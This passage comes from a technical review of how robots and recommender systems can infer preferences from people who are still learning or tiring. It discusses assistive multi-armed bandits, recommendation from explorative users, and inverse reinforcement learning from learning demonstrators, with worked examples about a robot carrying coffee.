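Such checks are too easy to detect ordinary tiredness. If β falls from 2 to 1, the owner's error rate rises from 12% to 27% on a query where the options differ in value by 1, but only from almost zero to 0.7% on a check where they differ by 5. She will probably pass every check in the session. Excluding everyone who fails a check also penalises people who stay longer. Someone who misses 2% of checks at random has a 4% chance of exclusion after one session and an 18% chance after five.

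Harder questions with a known answer are more useful. *Risky decision making* describes a choice between two gambles:

| Gamble | First prize | Second prize | Third prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% chance of $96 | 5% chance of $14 | 5% chance of $12 |
| C | 85% chance of $96 | 5% chance of $90 | 10% chance of $12 |

Gamble A gives at least as good a chance as gamble C of reaching any given amount of money, yet many undergraduates choose C. The share of such choices fell strongly over the course of the experiment. A change in taste can't easily explain that, since anyone who prefers more money to less should choose A, so the participants must have become better at comparing the gambles. A robot could apply the same test by asking its owner to choose between two nearly identical motions, one of which spills a little coffee, if the experimenter is sure that no owner wants the spill.

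People can also describe how they choose, but their descriptions do not always match their choices. According to Campbell and colleagues, Brouwer and colleagues (2010) asked respondents how certain they were as they went through a survey. Their answers suggested learning, but statistical tests showed no significant change in either weights or noise. Respondents may have become more comfortable with the task without choosing differently, or the tests may have missed a small improvement.

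Stated reasons are still the most direct evidence of whether a participant has learned, tired or changed her preferences, which choices alone can't settle. If an owner's choices no longer depend on clearance but she says it matters as much as ever, she has probably taken a shortcut. If she says the arm always had plenty of room, she has learned something about the task, and if she says she no longer minds a near miss, her preferences may have changed. This works best when the experimenter asks more than once. Keswani and colleagues asked participants to score the features and describe their strategy only after the fifth session, so they had no earlier account to compare with the final one.

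## What should a machine do when people are still finding out what they like?

Sometimes it is fairly clear why a person's answers will change. Someone who has just bought a household robot has never seen it carry a cup, so she has to watch a few motions to find out which she likes. But the robot chooses which motions she sees. If it infers too early that she likes the first one and keeps performing it, she may never see the one she would have preferred, and her later answers will seem to confirm the robot's guess.

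Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) formalized this problem in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, which remains the basic model of a machine that helps someone discover her preferences. In *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan (2026) recalls that the project grew out of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier model in which a person knows her own reward function and helps a robot learn it. He found that assumption strange because it can be hard to predict whether you will like durian or cilantro before you taste it.

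### Suggestions without rewards

In a multi-armed bandit, a player faces several slot machines with different average payouts, which she doesn't know, and plays one machine per round. To earn as much as possible, she has to find out what the machines pay without wasting too many rounds on bad ones. Researchers measure how badly she does by her regret, the expected payout she gave up by not playing the best machine every time:

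regret after T rounds = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

μ* is the average payout of the best machine, and μ(aₜ) is the average payout of the one she played in round t. Even the best strategies have a regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because they must occasionally recheck machines that look worse.

In the assistive version, the machines stand for things a person might like, and the payouts for how much she enjoys them. Each round has three steps:

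1. The person suggests an option, based on what she has experienced so far.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and carries out either that option or a different one.
3. The person experiences the option that the robot chose and learns how much she enjoyed it. The robot does not.

The robot has to work out what a person enjoys from what she asks for next, although her requests may reflect ignorance, curiosity or one bad experience.

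### A robot that copies its owner

Suppose the robot can carry a cup in two ways. The familiar motion is worth 0.5 to the owner every time. The new motion delights her on 70% of trips, which is worth 1, and spills coffee on the rest, which is worth 0. The new motion averages 0.7, so it is the better choice.

If she knew this, a very simple robot would do well. Chan and colleagues consider a person who suggests the best option more often than any other, with the same probabilities in every round. They prove that a robot that always carries out her most frequent suggestion so far has finite total regret, however long the two continue (Proposition 1). If she suggests the new motion 88% of the time, their formula bounds the expected total regret at 0.57, less than the regret from three rounds with the wrong motion.

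The same robot can fail forever if the person is still learning what she likes. Suppose she is greedy, meaning she always suggests the option with the best average so far. She tries the new motion once out of curiosity, and it spills the coffee.

| Round | Her average for the new motion | She suggests | Suggestions so far (new, familiar) | The robot performs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untried | New | 1, 0 | New (spills) |
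| 2 | 0 | Familiar | 1, 1 | Familiar |
| 3 | 0 | Familiar | 1, 2 | Familiar |
| 50 | 0 | Familiar | 1, 49 | Familiar |

When the count is tied, this robot follows her latest suggestion. From the second round on, neither has any reason to change. Her opinion of the new motion can't improve unless she sees it again, and each request for the familiar one adds to the robot's evidence that she prefers it. By round 50, she has lost 9.8 points. Because the first trip has a 30% chance of a spill, the average regret per round never falls to zero, however long they continue. Proposition 4 proves that this can happen when a copying robot assists a greedy person.

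A greedy person can also give up on a good option without the robot. In this example, the probability that she abandons the new motion for good is 43% if she acts alone and about 34% with the copying robot, assuming that she tries the new motion when the averages are equal. If the first few trips go well, the robot keeps performing the new motion for a while after she has lost interest, so she may come to prefer it again. Proposition 4 therefore shows that copying can fail to stop a greedy person from giving up on a good option, but not that it leaves her worse off than no help.

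The robot has to override a person occasionally to help her find out what she likes. Chan and colleagues describe a robot that tries each option at set times, whatever the person suggests, and otherwise carries out her most frequent suggestion (Proposition 2). The forced trials become rarer over time but never stop. If she usually suggests the option with the best average reward so far, her averages approach the true values and the average regret per round falls to zero.

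In the example, the robot might force a trial of the new motion in rounds 10, 100 and 1,000. If the trip in round 10 goes well, her average rises to 0.5 and she starts asking for the new motion again. By round 18, those requests have caught up with her earlier requests for the familiar one, and the robot switches. If the trip in round 10 also ends in a spill, she has to wait until round 100 for another trial. The guarantee concerns what happens eventually, so it offers little to someone in a session of 15 queries. It also doesn't account for how she feels about asking for one motion and getting another, because her reward in the model depends only on the option itself.

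### Why a poor strategy can be easy to assist

People who explore well can be harder to help than people who explore badly. In the simplest bandits, every payout is either 0 or 1. A well-known strategy called win-stay-lose-shift repeats an option after a 1 and switches at random to another after a 0. Someone who uses it without the machine's help never settles on the best option. With two options that pay out 70% and 50% of the time, she spends only 62.5% of her rounds on the better one, even after thousands of rounds.

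But her suggestions reveal every reward to the robot. After it performs a new motion, she asks for it again if she enjoyed it and for something else if she didn't. The robot can therefore reconstruct all her rewards and run the best known bandit algorithm on them instead of following her suggestions. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then do as well as an ideal player who sees the payouts directly (Proposition 5).

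They describe this as surprising, but it may have more to do with communication than with learning strategies. As they point out, a person could achieve the same without choosing between the options, by suggesting option 1 after every good experience and option 0 after every bad one. A button for "I liked that" would give the robot the same information and leave her free to suggest what she wants. The result also depends on her following the rule exactly. If she sometimes asks for a motion again because she isn't sure about it yet, the robot will record a reward that she never had.

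They also derive the minimum information her suggestions must carry about the best option (Proposition 6). If there are N options and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most f, this minimum is (1 − f) log₂N − 1 bits. With four options and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits. With two options, as in the cup example, the formula never gives more than zero, so it sets no useful minimum. In the simulations, however, strategies that revealed more in the first five rounds led to lower regret with assistance, with a correlation of −0.82.

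### Fifty rounds with simulated people

Chan and colleagues tested assistance with simulated people who had four options and 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 with some fixed probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a reward of 0 otherwise. The simulated people followed one of six strategies:

- The *epsilon-greedy* person suggests the option with the best average so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.
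- The *win-stay-lose-shift* person follows the rule above.
- The *Thompson sampling* person suggests each option as often as her experience makes it likely to be the best.
- The *upper credible limit* person favours options that could still turn out well, with some randomness. Researchers have used this strategy as a model of how real people play bandits.
- The *Gittins index* person follows a rule that is close to the best possible.
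- The *informed* person knows all the probabilities from the start and suggests the best option 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

They trained a neural network to play the robot for each strategy, by trial and error over many simulated games. They then paired every robot with every kind of person, over 100,000 games in the main comparison, and measured how much more reward the person earned than she would have alone. These are some of the results:

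| What the person does | Robot assumes the right strategy | Robot assumes she is informed | Robot assumes she is epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |
| Informed | +1.46 | +1.46 | +0.24 |

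A robot with the right model helped all four people who learn imperfectly. The person who used win-stay-lose-shift gained the most, and her regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without assistance. The person who used the Gittins strategy did slightly worse with a robot than without one. A robot that simply carried out her suggestions would have avoided this loss, so the trained robots were not quite optimal.

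A robot that wrongly assumed the person was informed did more harm than good for every kind of learner except one. The epsilon-greedy person suffered most. She occasionally tries a random option to see what it is like, and a robot that assumes she is informed is likely to treat those requests as mistakes and override them. That would prevent the experiments she needs. This is worse than what the copying robot did to the greedy owner, who had already stopped experimenting.

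The exception, the upper credible limit strategy, is the one researchers have used to describe real people. If people do behave like that, a machine that ignores their learning would still leave them better off than no help, but with only about half the benefit. The simulations therefore make a stronger case for modelling learning in general than for any specific estimate of how much real users would lose without it.

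A robot that knows the person is learning can still fail to help if it is wrong about how they learn. Chan and colleagues tried each of the five learners with robots built for the other four. These robots beat the one that assumed an informed person in 16 of the 20 pairings, but did better than no help in only 9. Epsilon-greedy was the best wrong guess. It helped all four imperfect learners and slightly helped the informed person. Its largest loss across the six kinds of people was 1.09 points, smaller than the largest loss under any other assumption. The informed person lost 3.09 points with a robot that assumed everyone was a Gittins player.

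This suggests that a designer who doesn't know how much people have already worked out should assume they are still learning. If the epsilon-greedy robot is paired with an informed person, it loses 1.2 of the 1.5 points it could have gained for her. If the robot built for informed people is paired with an epsilon-greedy person, the gap is about 6 points. The exact numbers are risky to rely on because they depend on the strategies chosen and on how widely the options vary.

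Even for a robot that only observes, early choices by someone who is still exploring can be worse than no data if the robot treats them as settled preferences. In a separate test, the researchers calculated what a robot should infer about the four options from five of the person's choices. When it wrongly assumed that she already knew what she liked, its estimates were further from the truth than its initial ones for three of the five learners: epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and the upper credible limit. The researchers mention only the first two, but their results show the same for the third.

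The robots' behaviour was easiest to interpret in another version of the game, in which the robot moved first and either picked an option itself or let the person pick. The robot learned to act in three stages. It first chose the options about equally often, which let the person find out what each was like. Then it let her pick and observed her choices, and in the last rounds it kept choosing the option she seemed to prefer. Robots trained with a person who already knew what she liked skipped the first stage.

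### When the person accepts, rejects or compares

Recommendation services face the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody has tried more than a tiny fraction of the available songs or restaurants. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) study a person who can only accept or reject what the system offers. For each option, she keeps a range of plausible values that narrows as she tries it, and she rejects an option only when another is clearly better. The system learns more from a rejection, because accepting can mean either that she likes an option or that she hasn't ruled it out.

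The system first builds up a person's experience by offering each option repeatedly until she rejects it, then moving on to the next. It starts eliminating the options she rejects only after she has accepted enough recommendations. To be right 95% of the time with four options and a standard version of her decision rule, the system collects 160 acceptances first.

A system that saw a person's enjoyment directly would need far fewer recommendations than one that sees only acceptances and rejections. If δ is the acceptable chance of error, the number needed grows in proportion to log(1/δ) for the first system and 1/δ for the second. Yao and colleagues prove that no method that sees only acceptances and rejections can do fundamentally better. To go from 90% to 99% certainty, the first system needs about twice as many recommendations and the second about ten times as many.

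*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a second model, whose queries are closer to the robot's. The system shows the person two items described by features, and she picks one. She has fixed weights θ but doesn't know them, so she estimates them from the items she has picked before. Her estimate is reliable only for items similar to those, so someone who has listened only to jazz can judge another jazz record but not an opera.

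The system keeps track of which weights are compatible with her answers, and each useful answer rules some out. Before it relies on an answer, it calculates how far her inexperience could have distorted it. If the possible distortion is too large, the system shows her a pair that widens her experience and doesn't use her choice to narrow down the weights. After a set number of rounds, it recommends what it estimates she likes best. This is a version of the routine that the simulated robots arrived at, with the first two stages mixed together.

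The system's performance depends on how fast the person learns what she likes. Over T rounds, total regret grows roughly as T^(1/2 + γ), where γ is close to 0 for a person who learns efficiently and approaches ½ for one who barely learns. If the system runs for 100 times as many rounds, its average regret per round falls to about a tenth when γ is close to 0, but only to about a third when γ = 0.25. As γ approaches ½, average regret hardly falls at all, because the system can't learn her preferences if she doesn't learn them herself.

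Yao and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, and it needs an upper limit on how slowly the person learns, which nobody has measured for robot owners. Its guarantees are also too loose for a short session. Even for someone who knows her preferences perfectly and never errs, their formula requires 73 questions to guarantee an estimate of three weights within 0.1 of the truth (with the weights scaled to a length of 1). The Fetch robot study used 15 questions. The actual error after 15 questions may be much smaller than the guarantee, but how much smaller can't be calculated from the theory.

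The problem is hard in these models because the machine cannot observe the person's enjoyment. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) lets a robot observe the rewards and uses them to correct for people who avoid risk too much.

### Real people with a suggesting machine

Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested a related arrangement with 52 people recruited online. Participants played six slot machines that paid between 0 and 4 points. Each played 30 rounds alone and 30 with each of four programs, in varying order. In every assisted round, the participant named a machine, saw which one the program suggested, and then made a final choice. This reverses the roles in the assistive bandit, where the person suggests and the robot decides.

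Two of the programs used a standard algorithm called UCB, which gives a bonus to machines that the player has tried less often. In the "horizon-aware" version, the bonus shrinks to zero by the last round. The other two programs were epsilon-greedy, with one suggesting a random machine 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time.

| Player alone | Average regret after 30 rounds |
|---|---|
| Horizon-aware UCB | 22 |
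| UCB | 23 |
| People | 23 |
| Epsilon-greedy, 10% random | 36 |
| Epsilon-greedy, 90% random | 40 |

Only the horizon-aware program helped people do better than they did alone, and the pair also did better than the program by itself. A program's own score was a poor guide to how much it helped. The two versions of UCB differed by one point when run alone but by 6 points when they advised people. Participants did about as well with the 10% random program as with ordinary UCB, although the random program's own regret was 13 points higher.

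People immediately switched to the program's suggestion in only about 4% of rounds, or roughly once per game. This may be partly because they had to name a machine first, and people can be reluctant to abandon a choice they have just stated. The advice seems to have worked with a delay. People took an average of 5.4 rounds to choose a machine that the horizon-aware program would have suggested when they played alone, but less than 2 when they saw its suggestions. With the 10% random program, they took about 2.5 rounds either way.

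This delay could mislead a robot that infers preferences. If the robot proposes a motion and its owner declines, the proposal may still influence what she asks for several rounds later. A robot that treats each answer as depending only on the current query would count her later request as independent evidence that she prefers the motion it proposed.

Pandya and colleagues also sorted the participants by hand according to how they explored when they played alone. Twenty-one tried everything and then settled on one or two machines, while 31 kept spreading their choices until the end. In the first group, 57% got their best score with the horizon-aware program, compared with 16% in the second. In the second group, 39% did best with the 10% random program. The researchers conclude that people do better with a program that explores as they do.

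That explanation is less convincing for the second group. Its members ended up spreading their choices almost evenly over the six machines, whereas a program that picks the current favourite at least nine times in ten should concentrate its choices on very few. The researchers matched the two curves by their shape over time, not by how evenly the choices were spread. Still, the difference between the groups suggests that one assistant won't suit everyone, as the simulations with mismatched robots also showed.

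The experiment is better evidence of how people respond to advice than of how they discover their tastes. Everyone prefers 4 points to 0, so the participants had to learn which machine gave the most points but not what they wanted. The programs also saw every reward and didn't need to infer anything from people's choices.

### Is there a fixed preference to discover?

The bandit models assume that a person's enjoyment of each option has a fixed average, like a slot machine's payout, which the person estimates more accurately with each try. That assumption fits the taste of durian better than it fits the people in the previous sections who seemed to construct their preferences as they answered. If the owner's early experiences shape what she comes to like, the order in which the robot shows her the motions during exploration could decide which one she ends up preferring.

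Exploration also takes effort from the person, which regret does not measure. The simulated people were as attentive in round 50 as in round 1, and they could rate an experience without getting tired of it. If a robot shows a real owner every motion several times before relying on her answers, her β may have fallen by then.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge two major limitations. They used simple bandit strategies in place of real human behaviour, so they couldn't say whether the results would carry over to people. Their environment also stays the same from one round to the next, whereas someone steering a robot arm has to learn both what she likes and how each action affects what she can do next.

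Chan has since become more critical of the paper. In his retrospective, he writes that narrowing the original project to bandits, partly because reviewers had questioned its scope, removed most of what made it interesting. He now suspects the setting may be too simple to teach much, and thinks a small application to real human data would have made the paper stronger.

He also explains why the problem is hard outside such simple settings. When a person knows her preferences, the robot needs only a probability for each reward function she might have. If she is still learning them, it needs a probability for each state of belief she might be in, each of which is itself a set of probabilities. He and his colleagues avoided this calculation by training a neural network on simulated games. This approach works only if the simulated person learns as real people do.

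According to Chan, nobody in AI safety has really built on the paper, mainly because such models were too hard to apply to large systems. By 2022, developers had settled on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which does not explicitly account for people who are still making up their minds.

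## What can be inferred from a demonstrator who is still learning the task?

A person can know exactly what she wants a robot to do and still demonstrate it badly. The robot's owner wants the coffee to stay in the cup, but when she first steers the arm from a keyboard, she doesn't know how far each key press moves it. In the assistive bandit, the robot chose what the person tried while she was learning. A robot that learns from demonstrations usually only watches, so it has to infer her goal from her clumsy early attempts as well as her better later ones.

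### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as finding the reward parameters that best explain what an expert did.

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. If the owner always steers around a vase, she may want to protect it, or she may prefer the other side of the table. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every behaviour equally good. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Abbeel and Ng (2004), who showed that a robot can imitate an expert by matching the expert's total for each feature, but that these totals don't identify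 how much weight the expert gives each feature.

A learner shows what she tried and gave up, which is missing from an expert's finished behaviour. Stuart Russell asked in 1998 whether a machine could determine someone's reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning", as Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) recount in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*.

### Replaying the demonstrator's learning

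Giles and Chan use two rules to describe a learning demonstrator. The first, F, turns her current beliefs w into a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The second, L, updates her beliefs after each demonstration. In their simulations, the beliefs are estimates of the total reward that each action leads to, and F applies the Boltzmann choice rule to those estimates.

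The observer knows both rules and her starting beliefs, but not her reward function. It therefore keeps a simulated copy of her for each candidate reward θ. All the copies start with the same beliefs, and the observer repeats four steps for each demonstration:

1. It uses F to calculate how each copy would act, given that copy's current beliefs.
2. It updates its belief in each candidate reward by Bayes' rule, using the probability of the real demonstration under that copy's policy.
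3. It scores what happened in the demonstration under each candidate reward. The same spill may cost one copy a lot and another nothing.
4. It uses L to update each copy's beliefs, as the demonstrator would have updated hers if that candidate were her true reward.

Giles and Chan call this a variant of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which normally has only the second step, with a fixed policy for each candidate.

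The replay makes order matter. In the first section's example, five answers for motion A and five for motion B left the robot at 50% in any order. Here, the observer has a reason to treat an early A differently from a late one, because the demonstrator had seen different outcomes before each one.

### Apples and bananas

The smallest example in the paper has two actions and two fruits. Action A usually gives an apple and action B a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are switched. The demonstrator likes one fruit and dislikes the other, and the observer wants to know which. Suppose she values the fruit she likes at +1 and the other at −1, and her β is 2.

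She starts with an estimate of zero for both actions, so her first choice is random and reveals nothing. Say she picks A and gets an apple. Her estimate for an action is the average reward it has given her, so her estimate for A is now +1 if she likes apples and −1 if she doesn't. Her estimate for B is still zero. The probability that she repeats A is:

- 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 1)) = 88% if she likes apples
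- 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (−1))) = 12% if she prefers bananas

If she does repeat A, the observer's belief that she likes apples rises from 50% to 88%. (These figures assume that the first outcome fully replaces her starting estimate. If she averaged it with the initial zero, they would be 73% and 27%.)

An expert already knows the odds and chooses actions by their expected reward, so an observer can infer less from her choices as the switching becomes more common.

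| Chance that the fruits are switched (ε) | Expert picks the better action | Learner repeats an action that gave her the fruit she likes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 69% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% |

Over two demonstrations, the expert gives two clues and the learner only one, because the learner's first choice is random. Even so, with these numbers, the learner reveals more than the expert once ε exceeds about 0.32. At ε = 0.5, the actions don't affect which fruit appears, so the expert's choices reveal nothing. The learner's second choice still reveals her preference, because she is reacting to the fruit that happened to follow her first.

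That advantage depends on her being naive, since a person who suspected that the two actions were equivalent would react less to a single apple. Even the naive learner eventually stops being informative, because at ε = 0.5 her average for each action approaches zero and she goes back to choosing at random.

The observer also has to see the fruit. If the fruit is hidden and ε is 0.5, a demonstrator repeats her first action with probability 0.5 × 88% + 0.5 × 12%, or 50%, whether she likes apples or bananas. A robot may see that the coffee spilled but not that the keyboard hurt its owner's wrist. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), which infers preferences while users physically adapt to a device, reports a similar problem. In tests with simulated users, leaving out outcomes that mattered to them sharply increased the error in the inferred preferences, while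 including irrelevant outcomes did less harm.

An outcome may be hard to score even when it is visible. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) discusses evidence that people value an outcome relative to the alternatives. Winning $1 feels much better when the alternative was $0 than when it was $10. The third step of the replay gives the same outcome the same score every time, so it would give a wrong estimate of what such a person learned.

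### Rewards that an expert can't reveal

Giles and Chan built a second example with four candidate rewards that differ only by bonuses the demonstrator gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it (reward shaping). An expert behaves identically under all four, so the observer's belief in the true one stays at 25%. A learner reacts to the bonuses before she discovers that they cancel out, and with β = 5 the observer became almost certain of the true reward over 500 demonstrations.

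Telling these rewards apart has little practical value while the environment stays the same, since the same behaviour is optimal under all four. It can matter when the robot moves to a kitchen where actions have different effects, because the bonuses may no longer cancel out.

In randomly generated tasks with 16 candidate rewards, a single demonstration from a learner revealed less about the reward than one from an expert, but 200 from a learner revealed more than 200 from an expert. Giles and Chan explain that an expert keeps answering the same informative question, while a learner answers many different questions that are each less informative. In most of these tasks, the learner had revealed more than the expert within 30 demonstrations.

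### The cost of the wrong model

A more natural test used a grid of 5 × 5 squares with one hole and two squares that gave rewards. Each reward could be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the observer started with 25 candidate reward functions and a 4% belief in each. The demonstrator sometimes slipped and moved at right angles to the direction she chose. When the observer had the right model, a learner with a β of 2 could reveal more than an expert, but at a β of 10 the expert revealed more.

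The results were much worse when the observer mistook a learner for an expert, or an expert for a learner. In the first case, the observer's belief in the true reward had barely risen above 4% after 181 demonstrations. It did about as badly in the second case. These figures are averages over 150 runs with a β of 2.

The first demonstrations caused the most error. An observer that expects an expert treats a beginner's wrong turn as evidence that she wanted to go that way. Its inferences from single demonstrations improved as the learner became competent, but its overall belief still included the early errors. Suppose each of the first ten demonstrations favours a wrong reward over the true one by a factor of 3, and each later demonstration favours the true one by a factor of 1.1. The observer would need about 115 later demonstrations to get back to even odds.

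Giles and Chan think this justifies the common practice of letting people try a task before recording begins. But for one type of learner, the early demonstrations were also the most informative to an observer with the right model, because a choice is easier to trace to a past experience when the learner has had few of them. Discarding practice is therefore easiest to justify when nobody knows how the demonstrator learns.

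The observer may need only a roughly correct model of how the demonstrator learns. The simulated learners differed in λ, a setting that determines how they assign credit for a reward. At λ = 0, the learner judges a move by its immediate reward and her current estimate of the next square's value. At λ = 1, she judges it by everything that happened until the end of the demonstration. When her true λ was 0.5, the observer's belief in the true reward reached at least 20% for every assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. Only the worst mismatches between assumed and true λ led to results about as poor as ignoring learning altogether.

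A belief of 20% in the correct reward is five times the starting value but can still leave 80% on wrong rewards. The test was also easy, because the observer always had the correct β and a learning rule from the right family. The result agrees with the simulations of the assistive bandit, where a wrong model of learning usually did better than none. But neither result shows how far a person's learning can differ from the model before the replay stops working.

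All these demonstrators were programs, and Giles and Chan leave open whether their model fits people. Their exact calculations also need one copy of the demonstrator for each candidate reward, which is easy with 25 candidates but impossible with every combination of continuous weights.

### Assuming that later is better

Other methods assume that the demonstrator improves, so they don't have to specify everything she believes. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Bob, who watches his friend Alice learn a board game. He doesn't know the rules and they share no language, but he can see which moves she drops and which she keeps. If he can work out what she is trying to achieve, he may eventually play better than she does.

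The method assumes that Alice correctly evaluates each action under her present habits, then shifts towards the better ones by the Boltzmann rule:

P(action a next time) ∝ exp(β × value of a under her present habits)

An observer that knows Alice's policy after the shift can take logarithms to recover the values, up to a constant in each situation. It then uses her two successive policies to calculate what she expects to earn afterwards, and subtracts this from the values to get the reward, up to shaping. A task with only one step has no later earnings to subtract, so if Alice picks A over B 88% of the time and her β is 2, the difference in reward is ln(0.88/0.12)/2, or about 1.

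In a small grid world, an observer that knew the learner's exact policies before and after a single improvement achieved the best possible score, 5.68, although the learner itself had improved only from −19.7 to 0.72. In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 moves after each improvement, and the learners used various methods.

| How the learner improved | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
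|---|---|---|---|
| As the method assumes | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The method also worked for three of four simulated robots, where the observer outperformed the learner's last observed behaviour. On the fourth, a one-legged robot called Hopper, the observer did worse than even the first behaviour it had observed. Jacq and colleagues suspect that Hopper fell over so often early in training that the observer treated lying on the ground as a goal.

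Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) object in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* that human learning includes mistakes and doesn't always improve from one attempt to the next. They assume instead that each change in the learner's policy follows the gradient, the direction that would raise her reward fastest from where she is. The observer looks for the reward weights that best explain the series of changes:

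minimise over ω: Σₜ ‖Δₜ − αₜGₜω‖²

Here Δₜ is the change in her policy at step t, αₜ is the size of the step, Gₜ describes how a change in policy would affect each feature, and ω is the list of reward weights. The assumption requires only that the step's direction be right, so a step that is too long can still lower her score.

Ramponi and colleagues' method found a good reward for Hopper where the earlier one failed. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because they described Hopper's reward by only two features, forward movement and effort, while the earlier method had to train a neural network. Both teams also skipped the start of training in their tests with simulated robots, and Ramponi and colleagues say the first steps were too noisy. These tests therefore left out the early demonstrations that could reveal the most in the replay model.

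### What exploration reveals

Guo and colleagues studied a demonstrator who plays slot machines while an observer sees which machine she plays but not what it pays. The observer must also know her strategy. Suppose she plays two machines in turn and drops one as soon as its average is clearly lower. How long she takes to drop it shows how much worse it is:

estimated difference in payout = 2 × √(2 ln T / n)

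T is the number of rounds she plans to play, and n is the number of times she tried the machine before dropping it. If T is 10,000, a machine she drops after 100 tries pays about 0.86 less than the best one on a scale from 0 to 1, and a machine she drops after 400 tries pays about 0.43 less. Someone who watched only the rounds after she had settled on one machine would learn which machine is best but not by how much.

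More exploration gives better estimates. Guo and colleagues proved that the smallest achievable error falls with the square root of the number of tries, so four times as many tries halve it. Their method comes close to that limit. With two machines, the demonstrators who spend the most rounds on the worse one are therefore the easiest to learn from.

Some exploration doesn't show how much the payouts differ. If the demonstrator tries machines at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the best, the moment she stops exploring doesn't depend on the payouts. Similarly, if a person practises by trying routes at random for exactly ten minutes and then repeats her best one, neither part of her session shows how close the alternatives were.

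Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume less about the learner and reach a more pessimistic result. If the observer knows only that the learner's average regret falls to zero, it can learn her best action but, in general, nothing more. Their proof uses a person who always chooses the first option. She has no regret whether she likes only that option or likes all of them equally, so the observer can't tell which is true. Guo and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because their observer also knows the learner's exploration rule.

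The same paper shows that an observer can also infer the rewards from a learner who never stops making Boltzmann errors. Her estimates of the rewards approach the true values, but she still sometimes picks a worse option. The observer counts how often she has chosen each option and uses the Boltzmann rule to convert the frequencies into rewards, without replaying anything. If her total estimation error grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, the observer's average error falls to roughly a tenth after 100 times as many rounds. As in the example with Alice, the observer needs to know β to do the conversion.

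None of this helps much in a short session. Guo and colleagues' main guarantee requires about 380 rounds, even for two machines that are as different as the scale allows. They developed it for scientific experiments, such as a search for the best way to charge a battery, where the demonstrator is a known algorithm. They leave human demonstrators, who are known to explore partly at random, to future work.

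### When the demonstrator tires

The assumption that a demonstrator steadily improves fails if fatigue outweighs learning. The simplest method that relies on this assumption appears in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which in one experiment ranks demonstrations by time and treats later ones as better. This worked well when the demonstrators were programs in training, which don't tire.

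Suppose the owner spills coffee on 10% of trips in the middle of a long session and 20% at the end. The robot pairs each late trip with an earlier one and counts the late one as better. When only one trip in a pair ends in a spill, it is the late one 69% of the time, so the robot would learn that she likes spills.

Fatigue does less harm to the method of Jacq and colleagues in a one-step task. If Alice's β drops from 2 to 1 but the observer still assumes 2, it infers a reward difference of 0.5 instead of 1, though it still correctly identifies the option she prefers. In longer tasks, the errors can also affect the observer's estimate of what she expected to happen next.

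The gradient method can handle occasional setbacks but not a steady decline. Ramponi and colleagues require every step size αₜ to be positive, so the observer can't represent a tired demonstrator as moving away from her goal. It has to treat her decline as a tiny step towards the goal plus error, or choose reward weights under which the decline looks like progress. The follow-up *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the learning rate is known in advance, which is harder to justify if tiredness slows her learning.

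Fatigue causes different errors in the replay model depending on whether it affects her actions or her learning. If she presses the wrong key but notices the result, the observer misreads one action but still updates every copy with what really happened. If she is too tired to take in the result, the copies learn something she didn't, and the observer may misread her later demonstrations as well.

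These results follow from the models' assumptions, not from observations of tired demonstrators. The newest work has extended the theory and simulations rather than adding such observations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses how well an observer can track a reward that changes while the agents are still learning. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* describes a method that learns how much weight to give recent answers from simulated users who adapt at different speeds.

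Tests of these methods on human demonstrations are hard to find. One obstacle is that nobody knows a real person's reward function, but an experimenter could supply one, as Ghosal and colleagues proposed for measuring β. The experimenter could pay one group of participants for apples and another for bananas, and neither group would know at first which action produces which fruit. The observer would see the participants' choices and the resulting fruit but not the payments. The experimenter could then check whether replaying the participants' learning identifies their group more often than treating them as experts does.

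## How can the inference allow for fatigue and drifting preferences?

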